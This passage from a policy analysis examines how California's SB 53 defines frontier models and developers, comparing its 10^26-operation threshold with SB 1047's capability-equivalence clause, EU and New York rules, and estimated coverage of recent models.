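It could not have worked like the old clause, however, because the regulations had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". The Attorney General could not use them to add poorer developers or developers well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General decided that such developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a report and a proposal to the Legislature.

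If a startup's model in 2029 matched the best models of 2024, the capability-equivalence clause would have covered it, however little it cost. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could not have covered it, because the startup would be neither rich nor near the frontier. The July text left room for a frontier-relative test of wealthy companies but left the hardest case, a cheap model that is still dangerous, to the Legislature.

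The bill also required the Attorney General to consider how early, how simply and how verifiably a company could determine whether it was covered. These were the Working Group's three practical questions. Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, praised the arrangement in its letter of support for following the group's advice on adapting thresholds.

### Which smaller models the July text covered

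The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on September 11. It lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including the exclusion of foundation models "that do not meet the compute threshold".

The July text of SB 53 used the operation count to choose which developers to cover, and its duties then extended to those developers' other foundation models of any size. Unlike SB 1047 at one stage, it did not use a smaller model's performance as a basis for covering it.

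Suppose a large laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then makes a smaller one with 2 × 10^25 that performs almost as well. A rival that has never trained a model above the threshold makes an equally good model, also with 2 × 10^25 operations. The coverage would be:

| Model | Capability-equivalence clause | SB 53 in July | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's large model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
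| Laboratory's small model | Covered if it matches the 2024 level | Covered unless the laboratory excludes it | Not covered |
| Rival's small model | Covered if it matches the 2024 level | Not covered | Not covered |

Like the capability-equivalence clause, the July rule could cover an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But it covered the model because of which company had made it, so the bill did not cover an identical model from another company.

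The laboratory could also leave a model out of its safety protocol if the model posed no material catastrophic risk and the protocol explained how the laboratory made such exclusions. This was closer to a test of danger than the capability-equivalence clause had been. It needed no common benchmark or 2024 comparison model, but it depended on the laboratory's own judgment.

The September change therefore removed a form of coverage that was useful and had created little uncertainty. A large laboratory already knew it was covered and could readily assess a small model distilled from its own larger one. The enacted law only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold.

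### The definitions that became law

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. The bill defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to large frontier developers.

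Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million limited the heavier duties to fewer companies, but the enacted law also added lighter duties for companies that the July amendments had left out. A startup with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have had no duties under those amendments. Under the enacted law, it has to publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. The law also counts affiliates' revenue, which the July amendments did not, so a large company cannot escape the heavier duties by placing its laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue.

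| Version of SB 53 | Developers covered | Models covered | Who can change the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Any with one model above 10^26 | Their foundation models of any size | Attorney General |
| July 16 amendments | The same, with revenue above $100 million | Their foundation models of any size | Attorney General |
| As enacted | Any with one model above 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Only models above 10^26 | Legislature |

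The bill's supporters and critics disagreed about the revenue test. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 appropriately focused on large companies and spared smaller ones that were less likely to develop powerful models. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet replied in a joint letter that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They quoted the Working Group's caution about size thresholds and its example of DeepSeek.

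The trade groups read the Working Group correctly, but they overstated the problem when they wrote that the bill applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, since smaller frontier developers still had the basic duties. Dropping the revenue test would not have covered an efficient company that stayed below 10^26 operations. For that, Wiener would have needed a lower compute threshold or some kind of performance test. The trade groups asked for a "risk-based framework" in their letter but did not propose how to measure the risk.

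Outsiders may also find it hard to tell who is covered. The law requires developers to publish a frontier model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. If a company releases a model without publishing this information, the public cannot easily tell whether the model was below the threshold or the company broke the law. The Working Group had warned about a similar problem, citing an earlier AI law in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered and widely concluded that they were not.

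### Adding later training to the count

The 10^26 figure includes computing for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer makes. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring process grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the better ones. This can take a great deal of computing after the original run ends.

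Suppose a developer trains and improves a model in three stages. The figures are invented:

| Stage | Operations in this stage | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| More reinforcement learning for an update | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The model is below the threshold when the developer first releases it, but the update puts it above, so the developer has to publish a transparency report with the new version. If the law had counted only the original training run, the model's compute total would have stayed at 6 × 10^25 however much the developer improved it.

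The law also counts compute that a developer "intends to use". A company that plans all three stages from the start is therefore a frontier developer as soon as training begins, while one that decides on the third stage only after release becomes a frontier developer later.

A developer might instead split its later training between two products. After reaching 8 × 10^25 operations, it could spend 1.5 × 10^25 on a version for programmers and another 1.5 × 10^25 on a version for scientists. It would have used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but only 9.5 × 10^25 to train each model, including the shared training. On the most natural reading, the law covers neither model, because it counts the operations used to train a particular model.

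A startup that adapts another company's model is better off under SB 53 than under the early drafts of SB 1047. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A startup that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^24 therefore has no duties as a frontier developer, even though the result may well be a frontier model. The trade groups still wanted the bill to state that the original developer was not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified.

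Counting later training makes the total more complete, but it remains a total of operations. If P is the compute for the original run and R the compute for everything afterward, the law covers a model when

P + R > 10^26.

The capability-equivalence clause would in effect have multiplied this total by the gain in efficiency since 2024. Suppose another company's methods are three times as efficient as those of 2024, and it uses 3 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Under SB 53, the total is 4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold of 10^26. The effective compute is three times that, or 1.2 × 10^26, so the clause would have covered the model.

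A more efficient method of reinforcement learning can keep a model below the law's compute threshold. If the developer in the table got the same improvement from 10^25 operations instead of 5 × 10^25, its total would be 7 × 10^25. The model would be just as capable, but the developer would have no duty to publish a report on it.

### From regulation to recommendation

The September amendments also removed the Attorney General's power to change the definition. Instead, the law requires the California Department of Technology to send the Legislature a report by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, recommending whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the Legislature can change these definitions, by passing another law.

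The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included this among the changes that addressed opposition concerns, but did not say who had objected or why. Neither Anthropic's letter nor the trade groups', as the committee printed them, discusses the updating power.

The Department can recommend anything the Attorney General could have adopted, including a test based on capabilities. It can also go further and recommend covering small developers or those behind the frontier. The Legislature acknowledges in the enacted bill's findings that models from such developers "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

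Under SB 53, changing the compute figure that determines which developers are covered requires a new law. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed a year earlier, would have let a state agency change its compute figures. Newsom signed SB 53 without that power, although he had asked for a framework that could keep pace with the technology. SB 53 does let the Office of Emergency Services make one related decision by regulation, which is to designate federal rules that meet specified conditions.

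#### How much time the change could cost

Suppose the Department's first report, at the start of 2027, recommends a lower operation count. If a legislator introduces a bill that winter, both houses pass it by September, and the governor signs it in the fall, it would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028, a year after the report. If methods become three times as efficient each year, developers would then need only a third as many operations for the same performance, or a ninth if the bill passes a year later.

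The Legislature can act faster by passing an urgency bill, but this requires a two-thirds vote. An Attorney General who began work on a new definition in 2026 could have had it ready by January 2027. A regulation would also have taken time, since the July text required the Attorney General to consider the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies.

Delay can also hurt the companies that opposed the rulemaking power, if any did. As training runs grow, the law may come to cover models that nobody considers dangerous. The Attorney General could have raised the threshold by regulation, but those companies will now have to persuade a majority in both houses and the governor to raise it, perhaps in a year when legislators have other priorities.

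#### The case for leaving it to the Legislature

The strongest reason to keep the decision with the Legislature is that the definition determines who must obey the law. Andreessen Horowitz had objected to SB 1047's updating power on this ground. The July version of SB 53 raised a further difficulty because the Attorney General would have decided which companies were covered and been the only one who could sue them for violations.

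Companies can also see a change in the law coming, because a bill goes through public hearings and recorded votes over several months. Until it passes, a developer can plan a training run around a known compute threshold. This matters most to a company near the threshold, whose duties might otherwise change while it is training a model. A legislature can also weigh tradeoffs that an agency usually cannot, such as whether catching more dangerous models justifies a heavier burden on startups.

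The July text already addressed much of these concerns. It confined the power to rich companies at the frontier, so the Attorney General could not have used it to cover the small developers whose burdens had dominated the fight over SB 1047. It also limited updates to a yearly schedule and listed what the Attorney General had to consider. These were close to the safeguards that Arnold and Bernardo had recommended. The text was weaker on expertise, since the Attorney General's office enforces the law and does not specialize in measuring AI models.

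A new law seems a slow and uncertain way to make a change within those limits, such as lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations for companies that already report hundreds of millions in revenue. A disclosure law also does little harm to a company wrongly included. The case for leaving the change to the Legislature is much stronger when it would cover small companies or replace the operation count with a performance test. But the July text already required the Legislature's approval to cover small companies. Of those two changes, it left the Attorney General only the choice of a new measure for large companies.

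## What each definition would cover among models released since 2024

In 2024, supporters and critics of SB 1047 had to guess how cheaply later developers would match a model trained with 10^26 operations. Companies have since released enough models to check those guesses. The April 2024 definition covers either five or all eight of the models examined here, depending on which model represents the 2024 level. SB 1047's $100 million test and SB 53 clearly cover only one.

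### Finding a 2024 comparison model

The clause compared each model with one trained using more than 10^26 operations in 2024, but nobody has identified such a model. The first model above that threshold in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Some of its training may have taken place in 2024, so a lawyer could argue that it counts as a 2024 model. But its training took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so it is a poor guide to what a run just above the threshold would have achieved.

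The scores of two other models can serve as low and high estimates of the missing score. Both are on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which suits a clause about general performance because it combines many benchmarks into one number. For comparison, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.2.

- The low bar is the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, at 129.4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A competent run of 10^26 would have done better, so this bar is too low.
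- The high bar is OpenAI's o3, at 147.3. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it the following April, and the score is for the April version. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A run of 10^26 operations using the more usual methods of 2024 would probably have scored lower.

### The models and what they took to train

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published enough about its models for outsiders to check the arithmetic. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

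6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9 × 10^24 from its own formulas. Both figures are about a thirtieth of the threshold, so the difference between them doesn't affect coverage. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour. This figure excludes staff and earlier experiments.

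*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The same arithmetic gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations for the original training run alone.

Most developers do not publish training costs. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply $1.70 per 10^18 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the successor to Grok 3, cost $490 million to train, or about $1 per 10^18 operations. The costs below, except V3's, are rough ranges based on those two prices.

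| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of training run | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million | Level with GPT-4o, according to *LLMs4All* |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $450–780 million | Not needed, since the operation count decides coverage |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | $4–7 million | 142.2 |
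| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | $5–8 million | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | $65–112 million | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $6–10 million | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | $10–16 million | Ahead of GPT-5.2 on reasoning, according to DeepSeek |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown | 158.2 |

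The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.5 runs from 145.1 to 154.6, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. On models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models. Because the method assumes a typical relationship between compute and performance, it overestimates the compute used to train an unusually efficient model. Using it to decide whether SB 53 covers a model with undisclosed compute would therefore amount to applying a performance test.

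### Coverage under each definition

The table below applies each definition as if it had been in force when the developer trained the model. Every entry is an inference from the estimates above, and no court or agency has ruled on any of them.

| Model | April 2024 definition, low bar (inferred) | April 2024 definition, high bar (inferred) | $100 million test (inferred) | SB 53 frontier model (inferred) |
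|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Grok 3 | Covered by operation count | Covered by operation count | Covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| gpt-oss-120b | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| GPT-5 | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
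| Kimi K2.5 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| GPT-5.5 | Covered | Covered | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |

Using the high bar instead of the low one changes three of the eight results, those for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which were all released by August 2025. The 2026 models pass both bars, so by then the missing comparison model would have mattered much less than it seemed to in 2024.

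These results use scores from finished models, whereas DeepSeek would have had to forecast V3's performance when GPT-4o was new. DeepSeek-R1 is a derivative model, made by training V3 further, so it might have met the definition without triggering any of the duties that applied before training.

The $100 million test and SB 53 classify every model in the table the same way. At Epoch AI's price per operation for Grok 4, 10^26 operations cost about $98 million, so the test's compute and cost thresholds nearly coincided in 2025, and none of these models falls between them.

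A longer table would have many "Cannot be determined" entries. Epoch AI thinks training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so the model could fall on either side of the threshold. Epoch gives no figure for most of the leading closed models of 2026.

### How fast the clause would have spread

The critics were right that matching a given level of capability would take less computation over time, and their argument also holds up well on how quickly this would happen. If methods became three times as efficient each year, matching the 2024 level would have taken about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 reached the low bar with a tenth of that before the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, came within a point of the high bar with about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, an eighth of the predicted amount.

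That is close to the sixteenfold yearly gain that seemed extreme as a forecast. It is only a rough measure of efficiency, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute o3 took to train, and some later models improved through reasoning or with the help of other models' answers. But a developer applying the clause would have had to count all of those gains.

The updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with 4.0 × 10^24 operations in May 2025, and about six months later V3.2 scored 146.5 with almost the same number of operations. A regulator who looked only at operation counts would not have seen the improvement.

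Even the smallest models in a product line soon passed the low bar. GPT-5 nano, the least capable version of GPT-5, scores 141.0, well above GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 nano, from March 2026, scores 146.2, about a point below o3. OpenAI sells these models for simple, high-volume work, but a law meant for the most dangerous systems would have covered them under the low bar and perhaps under the high one.

The 2024 level may already be cheap to reach. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scores 144.9, and its name indicates that it uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. Its training compute isn't known, but if Alibaba used as much text as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the original training run would have taken about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost $1 million or less. To reach 10^26 operations, Alibaba would have needed more than 5,000 trillion tokens, about 170 times as much text. An outsider can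 therefore be nearly certain that the model falls below SB 53's threshold without knowing the actual count.

The developers in the table are OpenAI, xAI and two well-known Chinese laboratories, not the academics and small startups that critics worried about most. By 2026, the clause would have covered most serious new general-purpose models, but fairly few companies were making them.

Many of those companies could have claimed the limited duty exemption in advance only if a stronger model was itself exempt. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had observed. Without strong evidence, their developers could hardly have certified under penalty of perjury that these models lacked hazardous capabilities.

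### Capable models that the compute tests miss

SB 53's definition covers Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which came out less than seven months later and scores about the same (148.2, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4). Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 5.0 × 10^26 operations, 86 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5.

Part of the difference may be that xAI used its compute inefficiently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked the improved methods other labs had. A compute test treats such a model as more important than a better one trained more efficiently.

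Kimi K2.5 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier analysis put the gap at three months and 7 points. DeepSeek says its V4-Pro is three to six months behind the frontier.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking problems. The model performed about as well as a four-month-old closed model on narrow tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer exercises. AISI's internal tests of earlier open-weight models had found a gap of six to ten months. On a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture, the gap was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight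 models*.

The lag is longer for models small enough to run on a personal computer, but Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to reach them in less than a year, according to its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Amending SB 53's definitions through the ordinary process would take about as long, counting from a recommendation. If SB 53 covers the first laboratory to build a dangerous capability, the state may learn of it from the laboratory's reports, but an open-weight model with the same capability could be available before the Legislature acts.

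Benchmarks may make the followers look closer than they are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", although *LLMs4All* rates R1 level with OpenAI's o1 in reasoning. The claim is surely an exaggeration, but a model can do well on benchmarks and still be much less useful in long, messy tasks. The equivalence clause would have counted the benchmark scores. Cloutier and colleagues think the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks for which customers pay Anthropic, so this defense of the compute tests is getting weaker.

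### GPT-5 and training after the original run

A developer can make a better model with less training compute. OpenAI probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for a model's original training as for everything afterward. New techniques for teaching models to reason then made the later stage far more productive.

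Epoch AI illustrates the savings with round figures. A developer that spends $200 million on original training and $2 million on later training could use the new techniques to cut the original training to $20 million and get the same performance. At about $1 for every 10^18 operations, the total falls from roughly 2 × 10^26 operations to 2.2 × 10^25, so SB 53 would cover the first model but not the second. The size of the saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

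OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller one because experiments on large models take longer and it was under pressure from competitors. The final run was cheaper, but OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 overall, including experiments. None of the California definitions counts those experiments.

It is less clear whether GPT-4.5 passed 10^26 operations. One Epoch AI list gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25, slightly below the speculative figure for GPT-5. But according to the essay on GPT-5, GPT-4.5 very likely took more operations than GPT-5 and, as a guess, only slightly fewer than Grok 4, which would put it several times above the threshold. These estimates are hard to reconcile, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4.5, one of the best-known models of 2025, met a legal definition that depends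 on the operation count.

Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to take more computing than GPT-4.5, because later training was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. By one estimate, it could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, later training that starts at 1 percent of the original run would equal it in eight months. SB 53 counts this computing, so later training could take a model past the law's threshold. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, but developers no longer disclosed enough for anyone to be confident that it was.

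### Computing at the time of use

A reasoning model can also give better answers by using more computation on each question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, uses 13 billion parameters per token, and its original training took roughly 2.5 × 10^24 operations. When it reasons for longer, it performs about as well as GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks, although it still does worse than the larger V4-Pro on knowledge and on the hardest multistep work.

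The extra computing for one answer is tiny compared with training. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter to write a token, so V4-Flash needs about 26 billion operations per token. An answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2.6 × 10^15 operations, about a billionth of the training total. A billion such answers would take about as much computing as training, but SB 53 would not add any of it to the model's count, because it isn't training.

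The April 2024 clause would have counted the better answers, but it did not specify how long a model could reason during a benchmark. V4-Flash might have matched the comparison model with a generous limit and failed with a strict one. Epoch AI's index doesn't settle this, since it gives GPT-5 the same score at medium and high reasoning effort. If coverage is meant to reflect what a user could do with a model, the generous limit makes more sense. It would also cover more small models. A developer might also discover a better way to use an old model long after deciding that the law did not apply.

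### Learning from another model

Distillation, or training a new model on a stronger one's output, can involve more than copying answers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a method in which DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming. The company then had a single model generate its own answers and adjusted it so that its word choices came closer to those the specialist models would have made.

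How much of this counts under SB 53 is unclear. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A developer could argue that training the specialists produced separate models, while a regulator could answer that they were steps toward the final one. On either reading, V4-Pro would stay below the threshold unless DeepSeek used about nine times as much computing on later training as on the original run.

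The question is harder when the stronger model belongs to another company. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the computing used to train the larger model that generated its data. Including it would show how much computing lay behind the small model's abilities. But someone who trained a small model on a few thousand of Grok 4's answers would then be counted as having used 5 × 10^26 operations, and would have no reliable way of knowing it.

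Better training data can have a similar effect without a stronger model to learn from. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports that a new base model matched V4-Pro's base model in DeepSeek's own tests while using far fewer parameters per token, and attributes part of the gain to more careful data selection. The clause would have covered such a model for its performance, whether the gain came from better data or another model's answers.

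## 2026: the first review of SB 53's definitions

SB 53 does not cover such a model if its developer stays below 10^26 operations. Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to make recommendations to the Legislature every year, which provides a regular occasion to reconsider this exclusion. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

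The Department can only recommend changes to the definition, because legislators removed the rulemaking power from the bill before passing it. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, wrote incorrectly that the Department "can update this definition".

### A definition meant to follow the frontier

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, sets an aim for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", "frontier developer" to developers of those models who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers.

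These aims are relative to the frontier. SB 1047's clause fixed its capability threshold at the 2024 level, but under section 22757.14, the definition should stop covering models of a given ability once the leading models are far enough ahead of them.

If "at the frontier" meant within ten points of the best score on Epoch AI's index, the threshold in April 2026 would have been 148.2, since GPT-5.5 scored 158.2. Kimi K2.5, at 148.2, would have just qualified. Grok 4, at 147.4, would have fallen just short, as would o3, the high estimate of the 2024 level. SB 53's present definition instead covers Grok 4 and leaves out Kimi K2.5.

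The ten-point margin is hypothetical. The section specifies neither a margin nor a measure, and a five-point margin would have excluded even GPT-5, then eight months old. It is also unclear whether a model must be among the best overall or only in some field. Arnold and Bernardo had suggested that updates cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. Legislators adopted neither criterion, so the Department will have to decide what to recommend for a general-purpose model that leads only in virology.

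Lawyers have also drawn opposite conclusions about which way the definitions will change. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats the yearly review as a guard against "scope creep", in which growing training runs bring more companies over the threshold. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) warns businesses that the definitions "will likely expand over time".

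The text allows for either raising or lowering the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, almost doubling every year. Most of those 200 could hardly be at the frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but capable models already fall below it, which supports lowering it.

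### What the Department has to consider

In making its recommendations, the Department must take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations on catastrophic risk
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether people can tell, before they begin to train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them
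- how complicated it is to work out who and what is covered
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

The first item contains the only firm instruction about content. Once a federal statute or regulation contains a definition, the Department must recommend a matching one, unless that would conflict with the purposes of SB 53. The Department must consider international standards and federal guidance but need not follow them. Other states' laws aren't on the list, although the Department could treat a definition that several states share as a "widely accepted" national standard, a category mentioned elsewhere in the section.

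The words "train or deploy" in the timing criterion leave more room for a performance test than SB 1047 did. The criterion is partly met if a developer can test a finished model and learn before release that it is covered, though the section gives preference to earlier answers where possible.

The last three items follow the Working Group's practical questions. Arnold and Bernardo had urged the group to add four more: how closely a measure tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clearly a company can predict whether it will be covered, and how well the measure stays accurate over time. The section already contains something close to the third, but its list has no counterpart to the other three.

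This omission favors compute thresholds, because an operation count does well on advance notice and simplicity at almost any level, even one that covers harmless models and misses dangerous ones. The Department can still consider danger, because it must assess evidence relevant to SB 53's purposes, which concern catastrophic risk. But nothing in the list itself would count against a simple definition that covered the wrong models.

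### Definitions elsewhere

#### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act has the closest thing to a working equivalence clause. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines relative to the frontier, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this test. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that count or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

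The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists the evidence it must consider:

- the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, which the Commission may also gauge from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is
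- the model's reach, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and its number of end users

DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be covered by either route. Its original training run took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3 percent below the European threshold. If DeepSeek used more than about 3 × 10^23 operations on later training, the presumption applies. If it used less, the Commission could still designate the model based on its performance.

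SB 1047's clause left the developer, and eventually a court, to decide whether two models were equivalent. Under the EU Act, the Commission decides, and the developer then knows whether its model is covered. An efficient developer may still have to wait for that decision, and it will avoid designation if the Commission never assesses its model. The Commission can also change the 10^25 compute threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. To follow this approach, California would have to give some agency a power much like the one it took from the Attorney General.

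#### New York, Illinois and Michigan

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had two definitions of a frontier model. The first, much like the definition in the later drafts of SB 1047, covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The second covered a model distilled from such a model at a computing cost above $5 million. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes the $5 million figure as covering smaller models in general, but the figure applied only to distilled models.

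The act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This made the definition a narrow equivalence clause. It had one advantage over California's clause, which was that the smaller model was compared with the specific model used to train it, so nobody had to estimate what a training run of 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024.

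The rule would also have missed many cases. A regulator would have had to show that the developer used the larger model's output and that the larger model was above both thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from specialist models that DeepSeek had trained, and these were probably too small to qualify. The rule would not have covered a developer that reached the same performance through better data or methods.

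New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The rewritten act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and it appears to have dropped the distillation wording. Illinois's SB 315 is also similar to California's law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

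New York has converged on California's text, which gives the Department a reason to keep the figure unchanged. The Reason Foundation recommends that states keep their definitions aligned by following the same national and international standards, so that developers don't have to follow a dozen sets of rules. But if New York copied the figure from California, New York's use of it is weak evidence that it is right.

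Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending thresholds instead of counting operations. According to the Reason Foundation, it covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model.

#### Washington

The federal government has no general definition that the Department would have to follow. Trump's executive order of June 2026, with its classified cyber tests, is neither a statute nor a regulation, though the Department might have to consider it as guidance. The order would be a poor model for California because a developer cannot predict its result on a secret test and outsiders cannot repeat it.

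Congress may supply a definition later. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and a blueprint that OpenAI published the same week. OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. If Congress did that with SB 53's definitions, the Department would have to align California's definitions with the federal copy, as far as SB 53's purposes allowed, and an outdated number could become harder to change than it is now.

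### Four possible definitions

The Department could recommend a different operation count, bring back some form of equivalence clause, adopt effective compute, or look at the developer instead of the model. The table compares these options against the section's practical criteria and the section's aim of following the frontier.

| Definition | Can a developer know in advance? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it follow the frontier? |
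|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher operation count | Yes | Yes | Roughly, unless the developer publishes the count | Only if efficient models are rare |
| Match with the best current models | Before release, but not reliably before training | No | Yes, once the model is public | Yes |
| Effective compute | Only if the state publishes the adjustment | No | No | Only if the state keeps raising the level |
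| Developer's size or spending | Usually | Fairly | Yes, if the accounts are public | It finds companies, not models |

#### A higher operation count

Raising the threshold would keep most of what companies like about the present law and exclude some of the 200 models projected for 2030. It would do little good among the models known so far. At 3 × 10^26 operations, the definition would still cover Grok 3 and Grok 4 but would exclude Claude Opus 4, even if its training compute was at the top of Epoch AI's estimated range. At 10^27, it would cover no training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026.

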